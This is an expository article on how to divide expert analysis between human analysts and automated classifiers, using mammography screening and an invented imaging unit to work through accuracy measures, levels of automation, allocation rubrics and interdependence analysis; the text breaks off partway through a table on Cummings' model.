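# Dividing expert analysis between human analysts and automated classifiers

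## What it means to divide analysis between people and classifiers

In expert analysis, a trained person examines evidence and reaches a judgement about it. A radiologist decides whether a breast X-ray shows signs of cancer, and a fingerprint examiner decides whether two prints come from the same finger. Much of this work is repetitive. In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and a conference or an arbitrator may have to settle the result. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists in such programmes read hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, and there are too few radiologists to do this work.

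A classifier is software that assigns an item to a category, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", or gives it a score for belonging to one. An organisation that acquires a classifier for work its analysts already do has to decide which tasks the analysts will do, which the classifier will do and which both will do. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this kind of decision *function allocation*.

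### Three decisions

Dividing analysis between people and classifiers involves several separate decisions, and a service can get one right and another wrong. If a hospital manager announces that "software now reads our mammograms," the staff still don't know whether the software marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at or decides by itself which women come back for tests. They also don't know whether it does this for every woman or only for those whose images look easy, or what happens when a radiologist and the software disagree.

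Dividing analysis between people and classifiers involves choosing which tasks to automate. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, begins by asking whether complete automation is mandatory (for safety, say) and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a chapter in a human–computer interaction textbook, describe three strategies for doing so: automate whatever the technology allows, give each task to the more capable of person and machine, or pick the division that costs least. They have doubts about all three. Automating everything possible leaves people with the tasks that designers found too hard or too expensive to automate. Those people then matter more than before, since an automated error may stand until one of them steps in. Comparing capabilities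 is hard in practice, and minimising cost requires accurate models that designers seldom have. Designers can also automate each step of an analysis to a different degree, and researchers have graded these degrees on a ten-level scale.

A hospital that hands cancer detection to software still has to choose which cases the software handles. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) treats this as a question of how to divide the cases, whereas earlier discussion had tended to ask only whether a human or an algorithm should do the task. Its method ranks cases by the expected human error minus the algorithm's expected error, and automates from the top of the ranking down. People then put the effort they save into the remaining cases, which can lower the error there too. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed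 a split of this kind for mammography, in which software decides the examinations it can assess with high certainty and a radiologist reads the others.

An analyst and a classifier can disagree only about cases that both have assessed. When they do, someone needs to know whose judgement stands. The philosophical paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes a person who replaces their own reasons with the machine's output from one who weighs the output together with those reasons. The argument for replacement is that if the software is right more often than the analyst, mixing in the analyst's own opinion risks making the result worse. The argument against it is that the analyst may have evidence the software lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor reading a chest X-ray, who may also have the patient's medical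 records when the software has only the X-ray. If the doctor and the software disagree, that may be a sign that the records contain something important.

Hornbæk and colleagues call the question of who has final control the "authority problem", and they point out that none of the three allocation strategies guarantees that a human keeps final control. For example, two clinics could run the same software on the same cases, but one could let the radiologist overrule a high score while the other sends the woman for further tests whatever the radiologist thinks.

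### Referral and deference

The verb "defer" is confusing in this field because researchers use it in both directions. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) studies software that can either predict or "defer the decision to a downstream expert". Machine-learning researchers still use the word this way. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) builds on a rule that hands a case to the human expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

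A year after the first of these papers, Mozannar and Sontag, writing with Satyanarayan, used "defer" to describe a person giving way to a classifier. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), they trained people to recognise when to let a classifier's answer stand, and described learning to defer as "the reverse setting". Lange also has in mind a person giving way to a machine.

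Because "defer" is ambiguous, readers can interpret the same figure in opposite ways. If an audit finds that a screening service "deferred in 20% of cases", one reader will conclude that radiologists decided those cases and another that radiologists gave up their own opinion in them. Using a separate term for each meaning avoids this confusion. *Referral* is the classifier passing a case to an analyst, close to the "decision-referral" of Leibig and colleagues. *Deference* is an analyst adopting the classifier's output in place of, or against, their own judgement. A designer can set the rule for referral before any case arrives. Deference mostly happens case by case and is harder to observe, because an analyst who agrees with the classifier may have reached the same view independently or simply followed it.

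### Fitts' list

The first well-known attempt to say which tasks should go to people and which to machines comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) lists six things people do better than machines and five that machines do better than people. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists for the American board in charge of developing air navigation. The strengths listed for people include perceiving patterns of light or sound and exercising judgement, while those listed for machines include doing repetitive, routine tasks and doing many different things at once.

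Fitts supported the entry on patterns by observing that people recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and that engineers had built no instrument as versatile. Judgement, on this account, comes from a large store of past experiences that resemble the present situation without matching it exactly. An experienced controller can draw on these in an emergency unlike any he has seen. Machines do not get bored, so they make fewer errors in routine work.

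If we read the list literally, it gives a rule: assign each task to whichever side is better at it. For image analysis, this rule now gives odd results. The list reserved pattern recognition and inductive reasoning for people, but image classifiers recognise patterns, and learning from examples is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts partly expected this, since he compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. By 1962 he regarded the whole attempt to make a list as a trap he had fallen into.

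Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports a different criticism, that such lists lead engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a person. Her own model, which matches automation to the kind of thinking a task needs, is partly a response to this criticism. The table she prints as Fitts' list has eight rows and differs from the 1951 original, so anyone who relies on "Fitts' list" in a design document should check which version they have.

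In a less famous passage that has probably aged better, Fitts considered how to divide work between people and proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision. Pilots know how much fuel they have and whether ice is forming, while controllers on the ground know the traffic and weather over a wide area. Applied to a radiologist and a classifier, the principle suggests comparing the evidence each has about the case at hand rather than their general talent.

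### Measuring accuracy in an invented imaging unit

To divide the work, a unit has to count how often its own analysts and classifier are each wrong on the kind of case it receives. A list of their general strengths doesn't include these error rates.

In this invented example, an imaging unit receives 10,000 images a month, and 200 of them are truly positive, meaning that they show what the unit is looking for. The example assumes that the truth is known at once. In a real service it often emerges only later, through a biopsy or a follow-up investigation, and sometimes it never does. *Prevalence*, the share of all items that are truly positive, is 2% here. The classifier gives every image one of three scores.

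| Score | Images | Truly positive | Share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% |
| Middle | 1,900 | 106 | 5.6% |
| High | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The unit has to choose a *threshold*, the cut-off score for flagging an image as positive. Two measures describe the results. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive images that a person or classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of negative images that they clear.

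If the unit flags middle and high scores, it flags 2,000 images, including 196 of the 200 positives, a sensitivity of 98%. But only 9.8% of those flags are correct, and the other 1,804 are false alarms. If the unit keeps the same software but raises the threshold to flag only high scores, it finds 90 of the 200 positives, a sensitivity of 45%, and 90% of its flags are correct.

Real classifiers behave the same way. *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes a model for finding eye damage caused by diabetes. With the threshold set at an estimated risk of 10%, the model's sensitivity was 64.3%, and 43.6% of its flags were correct. Raising the threshold to 20% lowered sensitivity to 45.2% and raised the share of correct flags to 61.3%.

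Analysts in the invented unit, working alone, have 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity. They find 170 of the 200 positive images and raise false alarms on 196 of the 9,800 negative ones.

| Who flags | Flags | Positives found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, middle and high scores | 2,000 | 196 | 98% | 81.6% | 9.8% |
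| Classifier, high scores only | 100 | 90 | 45% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Analysts alone | 366 | 170 | 85% | 98% | 46% |

Neither threshold makes the classifier simply better or worse than the analysts. With the lower one, it finds 26 more positives than they do but raises 1,608 more false alarms, and whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It is also impossible to tell from the totals which positives each side misses. The 30 that the analysts miss could include all 4 with low scores, or none of them.

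Overall accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, is a poor guide here. Someone who cleared every image without looking would be right 98% of the time and would find nothing. The analysts are right on 97.7% of images, so they score slightly lower by this measure.

The share of correct flags also depends heavily on prevalence. If only 20 of the 10,000 images were positive, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 8% of the analysts' flags would be right, down from 46%, and about 47% of the classifier's high scores would be right, down from 90%. For this reason *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* (2026), a review of AI for diseases of the cornea, recommends that studies report their results at the prevalence expected in actual use. A supplier's figures from a hospital where the disease is common may be a poor guide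 to performance in a screening service where it is rare.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary, especially in people. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in interpreting mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If specificity in the invented unit dropped by eleven percentage points for the whole month, the analysts' false alarms would rise from 196 to 1,274.

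The remaining measure, *calibration*, applies to classifiers that give a probability with each case. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the invented classifier printed "90%" beside every high score, it would be well calibrated for those images, since 90 of the 100 are positive. If it printed "99%" instead, each image would stay in the same band and sensitivity and specificity would not change, but an analyst who trusted the number would expect one false alarm in a hundred high scores and get ten. *Application of machine learning algorithms in predicting carotid artery plaques* (2024) describes the usual check, which is to plot predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. A unit has to repeat the check on its own cases, because a printed "90%" that is correct at a prevalence of 2% would be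 far too high in the unit with only 20 positives, where fewer than half of the high scores are right.

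## Choosing a level of automation for each step of the analysis

An imaging unit that knows how often its analysts and its classifier make mistakes still has to decide how much of the work to give the classifier. The best-known scale for that decision comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people control an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors from a distance with a computer's help, and described ten levels of sharing the work between person and computer. Johnson's report to NASA on aircraft cockpits, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, reprints the ten levels in wording close to the original. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented imaging unit's decision about whether a patient needs further tests.

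| Level | Who does what | In the imaging unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The analyst decides and the booking system sends the letter |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The software lists the possible findings |
| 3 | The computer helps with the options and suggests one | The software lists the findings and marks the likeliest |
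| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The software shows "further tests" and the analyst books them or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The software books the tests once the analyst clicks "approve" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | The software books the tests tomorrow unless an analyst objects |
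| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human afterwards | The software books the tests and adds them to the analyst's log |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | The analyst can look up a booking but gets no notice of it |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | The software reports only the bookings it rates as unusual |
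| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the human | The software also chooses which images to assess at all |

The original table ran to three pages, with one column for the human's functions at each level and another for the computer's. At level 5, for instance, the computer selects and carries out the action, and the human approves it. The short version that most people know leaves out these columns and mostly describes what the computer does. Someone who picks "level 5" from it can easily overlook that the level creates a job for a person, who has to know enough about each case to approve or refuse the action.

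The wording also changed between versions. At level 1 of the 1978 version, the computer carries out what the human has decided, but at level 1 of the short version it offers no help at all. Software that suggests a single course of action fits level 3 in the older wording and level 4 in the newer one. A contract or safety case that refers to "level 4" should therefore quote the description as well as the number.

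### Setting a level for each stage

A single level of automation for a whole service leaves out most of what a designer needs to decide, since software might collect all the evidence but make none of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides work into four stages, each with its own level. *Information acquisition* is gathering the evidence. *Information analysis* is turning it into an assessment, such as a score. *Decision and action selection* is choosing what to do, and *action implementation* is doing it.

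The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Split the work into the four stages.
2. Propose a level for each stage.
3. Work out what those levels would do to the people involved, and change any level that would harm their performance.
4. Check the remaining levels against the reliability of the automation and the cost of its errors.
5. Revise the levels and go through the checks again.

For step 3, *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010) lists four areas to examine. Mental workload is how much the person has to attend to and work out. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Complacency is no longer checking automation because it usually works, and skill degradation is losing an ability through lack of practice.

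Parasuraman and his co-authors make the question in step 4, whether the software is accurate enough, secondary, though many buyers would start with it. They do so because software that is nearly always right can still leave people unable to catch its errors.

### Levels for the imaging unit

Suppose the unit's manager wants to save as much reading time as possible and proposes the levels in the third column of this table. The ten descriptions are about options and actions, so the unit has to interpret them loosely for the first two stages.

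| Stage | Work in the unit | First proposal | After the checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquisition | Fetching the new image, earlier images and referral notes | 7 | 7 |
| Analysis | Scoring the image | 10 | 7 |
| Decision | Choosing further tests or none | 6 | 4 |
| Action | Sending the letter and booking the tests | 7 | 5 |

Under the first proposal, the classifier scores all 10,000 images and forwards only the 2,000 with middle or high scores. The software books further tests for these 2,000 patients unless an analyst stops it in time. The other 8,000 patients get an all-clear that no analyst has reviewed.

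The analysts' workload seems to fall by four fifths, but they must now review each flag by a deadline, and 1,804 of the 2,000 flags are false alarms. If they review only half the flags in time, about 900 people will receive a needless letter, even if the analysts judge every image they reach perfectly. The deadlines will be hardest to meet when several analysts are away.

Analysts who never see the low-scoring images also lose situation awareness, because they can't tell whether a scanner has started to produce fainter pictures. The only symptom might be a shorter list of images to review, which everyone would welcome and so might not investigate.

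The manager could respond by asking analysts to approve the 8,000 all-clears as well. Only 4 of those patients have a positive image, so an analyst who approved everything without looking would be right 1,999 times in 2,000. That encourages complacency, because careful checking would almost never find a mistake.

If the analysts stop reading ordinary images, their skill may also fade. If the software then failed for a week, they would have to read about 2,300 unsorted images, most of them the ordinary kind they no longer practise on.

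The check on reliability and the consequences of errors also weighs against the proposal. Automatic decisions would send 1,804 people for needless tests at the lower threshold and miss 110 of the 200 positive images at the higher one. If a missed finding can delay treatment, the unit has good reason not to automate the decision for every image at either threshold.

The last column of the table shows a more cautious design. The software scores every image and shows them all to the analyst with their scores. It recommends an action, but the analyst decides. It then prepares the letter and sends it only if the analyst approves.

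This design protects skill and situation awareness, but the analysts again have to read 10,000 images. If the unit bought the classifier because it had too few analysts, it has gained very little. It could repeat the procedure and propose level 7 only for the decision on low-scoring images, which would leave the analysts 8,000 fewer images to read but 4 positive ones undetected. The procedure makes this trade-off explicit but gives no way to weigh hours saved against skills lost and findings missed, so two competent teams could follow it faithfully and choose different levels.

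### The profile of a coaching tool

*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (Arakawa and Yakura, 2022) includes a profile of this kind for REsCUE, a tool the researchers built for executive coaches. During a session, a coach watches the client's posture and movements for signs of what the client isn't saying. The researchers first tried software that recognised emotions and picked out important remarks. Expert coaches began to ignore it once its output contradicted what they saw.

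REsCUE fits a Gaussian mixture model to the client's past behaviour and picks out the moments that are least likely under that model. It shows the coach these moments beside the most typical ones. It doesn't name emotions, and the coach works out what the change means, if anything.

Arakawa and Yakura use the short version of the scale to rate REsCUE at level 10 for acquisition and analysis and at level 1 for decision and action. They explain that the system handles observation because coaches observe inconsistently while they are busy running the session, and because they can easily ignore an unhelpful cue. They say it leaves interpretation to coaches because coaches do it well, whereas software does it unreliably and a wrong interpretation can misdirect the session.

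The designers gave these ratings to their own tool, and one of their reasons is weak. They call its detection highly reliable because it uses no hand-written rules or training data that could bias it. That removes some sources of error, but it doesn't show that the tool finds the moments that matter. By their own account, it also detects events like a client taking a personal organiser out of a briefcase, and most such cues mean nothing.

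The profile is still defensible because the coach is in the room, sees the whole session, and may notice what the software misses. In the imaging unit, level 10 for analysis is safe in this way only while analysts also look at the images the classifier passes over, and it is much riskier if they see only the images it selects.

Arakawa and Yakura also found a use for the tool in training. In their later system, INWARD, a novice coach and an expert separately mark which detected cues were informative and explain why, then discuss where they differ. People therefore don't have to lose their skill when the analysis stage is fully automated, provided someone sets aside time for them to practise interpretation.

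Arakawa and Yakura repeat an example from the 2000 paper in which the same reasoning favours more automation. A ground proximity warning tells pilots to pull up when their aircraft is about to hit the ground, which is level 4 for the decision. Pilots often perform worse at that moment, and an error means a crash. Arakawa and Yakura report that the warning is being replaced by automatic collision avoidance, which is level 7 because it takes control if the pilot doesn't. High stakes therefore don't by themselves call for a low level of automation. A designer also has to consider how well the person will perform when making the decision, and an analyst with a day to study an image is likely to do better than a pilot with a few seconds to react.

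### A rubric for choosing before the software exists

Arakawa and Yakura could judge the reliability of a tool they had already built, but organisations often have to choose a role for software at an earlier stage. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, provides a scoring rubric for this choice. The rubric replaces the ten levels with three modes. In *automation*, the software does the whole task. In *augmentation*, it gives information or a recommendation and a person decides. In *collaboration*, the person and the software take turns building on each other's contributions.

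The rubric has 18 criteria in three groups:

- Eight concern the task: whether it involves a decision, how many steps and pieces of information it has, how much the surrounding situation changes, how far its parts depend on each other, how much cases vary, how much uncertainty comes from missing information, how much comes from poor understanding, and whether the work relies on knowledge that is hard to write down.
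- Six concern the workers and the consequences: whether people need to know what happened in the task, whether they need to keep up the skill, whether their workload is too high, whether errors have serious consequences, whether there are social or ethical reasons for a human to decide, and whether people find the task meaningful.
- Four concern what the organisation needs: greater scale, greater efficiency, continued accuracy, or something new such as a discovery.

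An answer that favours automation scores 0, one that favours keeping a person involved scores 2, and one that favours collaboration scores 4. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and added up the scores. High stakes, for example, count for more than complexity. A higher total means a stronger case for human involvement.

They tried the rubric on three kinds of scientific work, after interviewing 4 specialists in growing protein crystals, 12 genome researchers and 8 curators of biological collections.

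| Work | Task | Score | Recommended mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein crystallisation | Choosing the first set of conditions | 30 | Augmentation |
| | Judging whether usable crystals have formed | 24 | Augmentation |
| | Choosing follow-up conditions | 35 | Collaboration |
| Genome annotation | Finding genes in the sequence | 35 | Collaboration |
| | Identifying what the genes do | 35 | Collaboration |
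| | Checking the quality of the final dataset | 30 | Augmentation |
| Biological collections | Photographing specimens and labels | 16 | Automation |
| | Transcribing the labels | 25 | Augmentation |
| | Checking the transcriptions | 29 | Augmentation |

The recommendations are plausible. Photographing specimens is routine. When genome researchers can't find a gene's function in a database, they want to look elsewhere, such as in the literature, and nobody can specify that search in advance. Specialists choosing follow-up conditions for a protein don't fully understand how the conditions affect the crystals. Judging whether crystals have formed is probably the task closest to the imaging unit's work, since the specialist has to decide whether something is present and whether it is good enough to act on. That task scored 24, the lowest total among the tasks that kept a person involved.

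The totals are less trustworthy than the questions. Two researchers scored each task. They gave opposite answers on about 20% of the scores, which they resolved by discussion, and differed by less on another 15%, which they averaged. The boundaries between modes are based on how these nine totals happened to cluster, so a task that scored 20 would have no clear recommendation. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that adding points wrongly treats the three modes as steps on a single scale. They also didn't build any of the systems they recommended to see whether the choice was right.

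The rubric also leaves out the software's accuracy, because it is meant to guide a choice made early in design. An imaging unit could use the 18 questions as a checklist before it talks to suppliers, then turn to the procedure from 2000 once it has error rates. The two approaches agree that automating the gathering of information, its analysis and the execution of actions tends to bring more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision, which is the pattern in the literature that Irons and colleagues reviewed.

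### Automation changes the work that remains

In 2002 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that moving a task from a person to a machine changes the rest of the person's work, because automation creates new tasks and new ways to fail. They were objecting to much of function allocation, in which designers tend to assume that the rest of the work stays the same.

Johnson finds the same substitution assumption in the design of modern cockpits, where the flight computer took over most of the flying in normal conditions. Pilots now have to put air traffic instructions into a form the computer accepts and watch for conditions it can't handle. Johnson cites a 1989 study by Earl Wiener, who found that advanced cockpit automation had increased pilots' workload. It relieved them of manual control but gave them more to monitor and interpret.

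The imaging unit can expect similar new tasks. When the classifier flags an image that looks normal, the analyst has to work out what triggered the flag. Someone has to recheck the scores after each software update, and someone has to explain to patients why the classifier raised an alarm that the analyst dismissed.

Parasuraman and colleagues accept the premise of this objection to their 2000 procedure. They write in their abstract that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination, and their checks on workload and skill are meant to catch such effects. The procedure's weakness is that the designer starts by dividing up the existing work, so the table has no rows for tasks that automation will create. A designer can fix this by adding the new tasks after each revision and running the checks on them too, but the five steps don't include this.

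### Leftover allocation

Researchers call the strategy of automating everything possible *leftover allocation*. Johnson says people then have to "pick up" functions scattered throughout the work. Nobody has asked whether those functions make a sensible job, and they often include monitoring the automation, which people do badly. In 1951, Fitts suggested that machines should monitor people instead.

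The tasks left to people also tend to arrive at bad times, because automation works best in ordinary conditions, when people have capacity to spare, and fails in unusual ones, when they are already busy. Average workload can fall while the peaks get higher. The organisation usually still holds people responsible for the result, even when they lack the information or the means to change what the automation does. Johnson calls this a mismatch between responsibility and authority, and notes that it forces people to monitor far more than they otherwise would.

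In the imaging unit, the work left for analysts might be blurred images that the classifier can't score, patients with unusual anatomy, the 1,900 middle scores, and complaints about letters sent in error. An analyst could handle any one of these, but all of them together make a day of hard cases and interruptions, without the ordinary images that help an analyst remember what normal looks like.

The objection is decisive against a policy of automating whatever the technology allows. It has less force against the procedure of 2000, which lets a designer decline to automate something a machine could do. But that procedure sets levels one stage at a time, and four reasonable choices can still produce a job that is unreasonable as a whole. The designer can guard against this by writing out everything one analyst would do in a day under the proposed levels and checking whether that person would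 have the time, information and authority to do it.

### Systems at the same level can behave differently

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who design robots and software to work in teams with people, raised another objection to levels of automation in 2017. A level describes how much the machine does, but they argued that designers mostly need to know how the person and the machine will work together.

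Two classifiers that the unit might buy could both be at level 4 for the decision, even though an analyst can check one far more easily than the other. One might display only the word "positive", while the other outlines the area that raised the score, gives a calibrated probability, and lets the analyst supply an earlier image and run the analysis again.

The level also doesn't show how much the machine influences the outcome. A level 4 system in effect makes the decision if hospital policy requires analysts to order every test the software suggests. If analysts routinely cancel the bookings the software has made, a level 7 system may change very little.

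Choosing a level of automation for each stage doesn't determine whether the operator can see what the automation is trying to do or make it stop. A 1994 air accident at Nagoya shows what can go wrong when the operator can't. According to Johnson's NASA report, the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing, while the first officer was trying to continue the approach. He pushed on the control column and felt strong resistance, but he didn't know that the autopilot was causing it, and his pushing didn't disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft crashed and people died.

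### Replies from the defenders

Thomas Sheridan answers in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. He writes that they never meant their original 1978 report to guide design, and that a scale of levels can take many forms. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't cover the 2000 paper, which he also co-wrote, because that paper explicitly offers a basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

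Christopher Wickens, the third author of the 2000 paper, defends its use in design. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017), he responds to criticism from the engineer David Kaber with a trade-off model, in which moving automation to a higher level or a later stage improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model can address some of Kaber's concerns. On this view, designers can predict what will improve and what will worsen when they raise the level of automation, even if they can't look up the right level in a table.

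Researchers dispute whether the prediction holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, also responding to Kaber, agree with much of his criticism. They think that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want researchers to study the problems of real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial tasks. If they are right, the imaging unit should check any predicted gain or loss in its own reading room.

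Mica Endsley's case for levels of automation depends on the intermediate levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which she wrote with Kaber before he became a critic of levels, examined various levels in a dynamic control task. The idea was that intermediate levels would keep operators involved, so they would have less trouble when they had to take over. Designers who think only of manual or automatic would never consider those options, so the scale is useful at least for generating them. But operators in a control task follow a situation as it develops, while an image analyst judges separate cases, so a level that keeps an operator engaged may do less for an analyst.

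The replies show that levels of automation are a useful vocabulary and a reasonable first step. None of them addresses the two level 4 classifiers, so a designer needs another method for that case.

### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson and his colleagues propose *interdependence analysis*. The designer breaks the work into small tasks and lists what each one requires, such as seeing a faint shadow or knowing the patient's history. For each requirement, the designer asks which party could meet it, how reliably, and whether the other could help. Wherever one party relies on the other, the design has to support that reliance by making each party's relevant state and reasoning *observable* to the other, its behaviour *predictable* enough for the other to plan around, and its actions *directable* by the other.

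For an analyst who checks the classifier's result on one image, the lists might look like this:

| | What the analyst needs from the classifier | What the classifier's operators need from the analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observable | The score, the area that raised it, the images and records it used, and a warning if image quality is too poor | The analyst's own finding and, where it differs from the score, the reason |
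| Predictable | The same score for the same image, known error rates for each band of scores, and notice before any update or change of threshold | A stable definition of "positive", so that disagreements are comparable from month to month |
| Directable | Ways to reject a flag, add a missed finding, rerun the analysis with the right earlier image, and hold back a letter | A way to request a clearer image or a second look |

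The table turns a vague requirement such as "the analyst supervises the software" into features that a buyer can request and an auditor can check for. For example, if the supplier can't say which earlier images the classifier used, the analyst can't tell whether a disagreement with the classifier comes from different evidence or different judgement.

Applying the method to the first proposal for the unit reveals a fault that the level alone doesn't. Level 6 gives the analyst time to stop a letter, which makes the software directable in principle. But if the list of pending letters shows only names and dates, the analyst has no grounds for stopping any particular one and can't make good use of the power to intervene.

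Interdependence analysis takes longer than choosing four numbers, and it doesn't determine how much to automate, because two quite different divisions of the work could both satisfy every cell of the table. There is also little evidence yet on when closer interaction is worthwhile. Irons and colleagues found good guidance in the literature on choosing between full automation and keeping a person involved, but much less on when collaboration is better than a plain recommendation. A small unit could sensibly use the stages and levels to narrow the options, then write out the three lists for the one or two designs that remain.

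### What designers use now

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent review. Its five authors, all staff members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, screened 8,729 publications and kept 123. Levels of automation still dominate this literature. Of the 123 publications, 112 discuss them, and most of the qualitative methods derive from the 1978 scale or the 2000 model. The remaining papers treat people and machines as jointly in control, often in work with robots.

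About 39% of the sources describe purely qualitative methods, in which designers choose an allocation from descriptions and expert discussion, without measurement. Another 24% describe quantitative methods, and 27% describe methods that mix the two. Dickerson and colleagues expected the quantitative methods to be newer, but found no meaningful relation between a method's type and its year of publication. *Function Allocation*, which reports the initial findings of a similar review, is also meant to give designers more than descriptions of who does what.

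These figures count publications, so they show what researchers write about and only indirectly what designers do. Dickerson and colleagues posted the review as a preprint, before peer review. They also dropped every search term that returned more than 1,000 results, giving "function allocation" and "levels of automation" as examples of topics that broad. They recovered 44 sources from reference lists. They left out research on driving and were interested in control rooms, where operators manage a continuous process.

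That last point affects how widely their main finding applies. The papers overwhelmingly recommend levels 5 and 6, at which the machine acts once a person approves (level 5) or unless a person steps in (level 6), but a recommended level is of little use without the threshold and error rates that go with it. In the imaging unit at the lower threshold, nine flags in ten are wrong, so level 6 would send a letter for every flag that an analyst fails to reach, most of them needless. Level 6 would do far less harm at the higher threshold, where nine flags in ten are right, although the unit would still need another way to find the 110 positive images with lower scores.

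The papers also favour *dynamic allocation*, in which the division of work changes as conditions change. Of the 123 sources, 111 discuss how to keep people involved, and according to Dickerson and colleagues, all 111 prefer it to a fixed division. One method they describe gives a robot more of an assembly job when the human worker slows down or makes too many errors, and hands the tasks back when the worker recovers. The imaging unit could similarly let the software clear more images when a backlog builds up. But then two patients with identical images might get different treatment because one came in a busy week. The unit would also have to record the level of automation used for each image to be able to work out later which arrangement had missed a finding.

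Nearly all the papers that discuss keeping people involved give the human authority over decisions, and they want the human alone to decide where the risk is high. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this is because current automation can't develop and exercise judgement and expertise. But decisions differ in how much judgement and expertise they need. Ordering a repeat of a blurred image takes very little, while interpreting a faint shadow in a patient with an unusual history may take a great deal. Both belong to the decision stage, so both would get the same level of automation.

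## Matching automation to the kind of thinking a task needs: Cummings' model

Two tasks at the same stage of an analysis can require different kinds of thinking. Mary Cummings, a systems engineer, used that difference to work out what to automate. Her model builds on a classification of human behaviour from research on industrial control rooms.

### Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour

Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set out the classification in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Designers of control rooms needed to predict what operators would do on an ordinary day and in a rare accident, and he doubted that one model of human performance could cover both. He distinguished three kinds of performance:

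- *Skill-based* behaviour is smooth, practised action that runs without conscious control once the person has formed an intention, as in handwriting or riding a bicycle. People usually can't describe how they do it or what information they use.
- *Rule-based* behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure. The person may have worked it out from experience or learnt it from someone else, much like a recipe, and can usually report it.
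- *Knowledge-based* behaviour takes over in unfamiliar situations that no stored rule fits. The person sets an explicit goal, uses a mental model of how the system works to predict what various plans would do, and chooses one.

In Rasmussen's example, a single flow meter on a control panel can prompt all three. An operator holding the needle at a set point corrects each deviation as it appears, which is skill-based behavior. An operator who sees a wrong reading while the valve is closed applies a rule and recalibrates the meter. If the reading is still wrong afterwards, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to reason about possible causes, such as a leak.

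People find it hard to move from following rules to reasoning. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator told Congress that the crew "were still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although no procedure existed for what was happening. An image analyst could get stuck in the same way by trying to fit a strange finding into one of the categories on the report form.

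### Expertise and uncertainty

One of Cummings' two additions in 2014 was *expertise*, a fourth kind of behaviour above knowledge. On her account, people can become knowledgeable by repeating a task, but they become experts only by using their knowledge under very different conditions. Of two pilots with the same number of flying hours, the one who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than the one who has had none. Experts use judgement and intuition to assess a situation quickly, without comparing every possible plan.

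She also added *uncertainty*, which arises when nobody can determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded. It can come from outside a system, as when birds get into an aircraft engine, or from inside, through variable human performance, failing sensors or software that relies on chance.

Cummings combined these ideas in a figure that places skills, rules, knowledge and expertise in order from bottom to top, with uncertainty increasing towards the top. The advantage shifts from computers at the bottom to people at the top. She turns the figure into advice in a table in the same paper, shown here with her examples from aviation.

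| Behaviour | What to automate | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill-based | Best candidate for automation, if reliable sensors report the system's state and its errors | Keeping an aircraft at the right heading, altitude and speed |
| Rule-based | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested | Following the procedure for an engine warning light |
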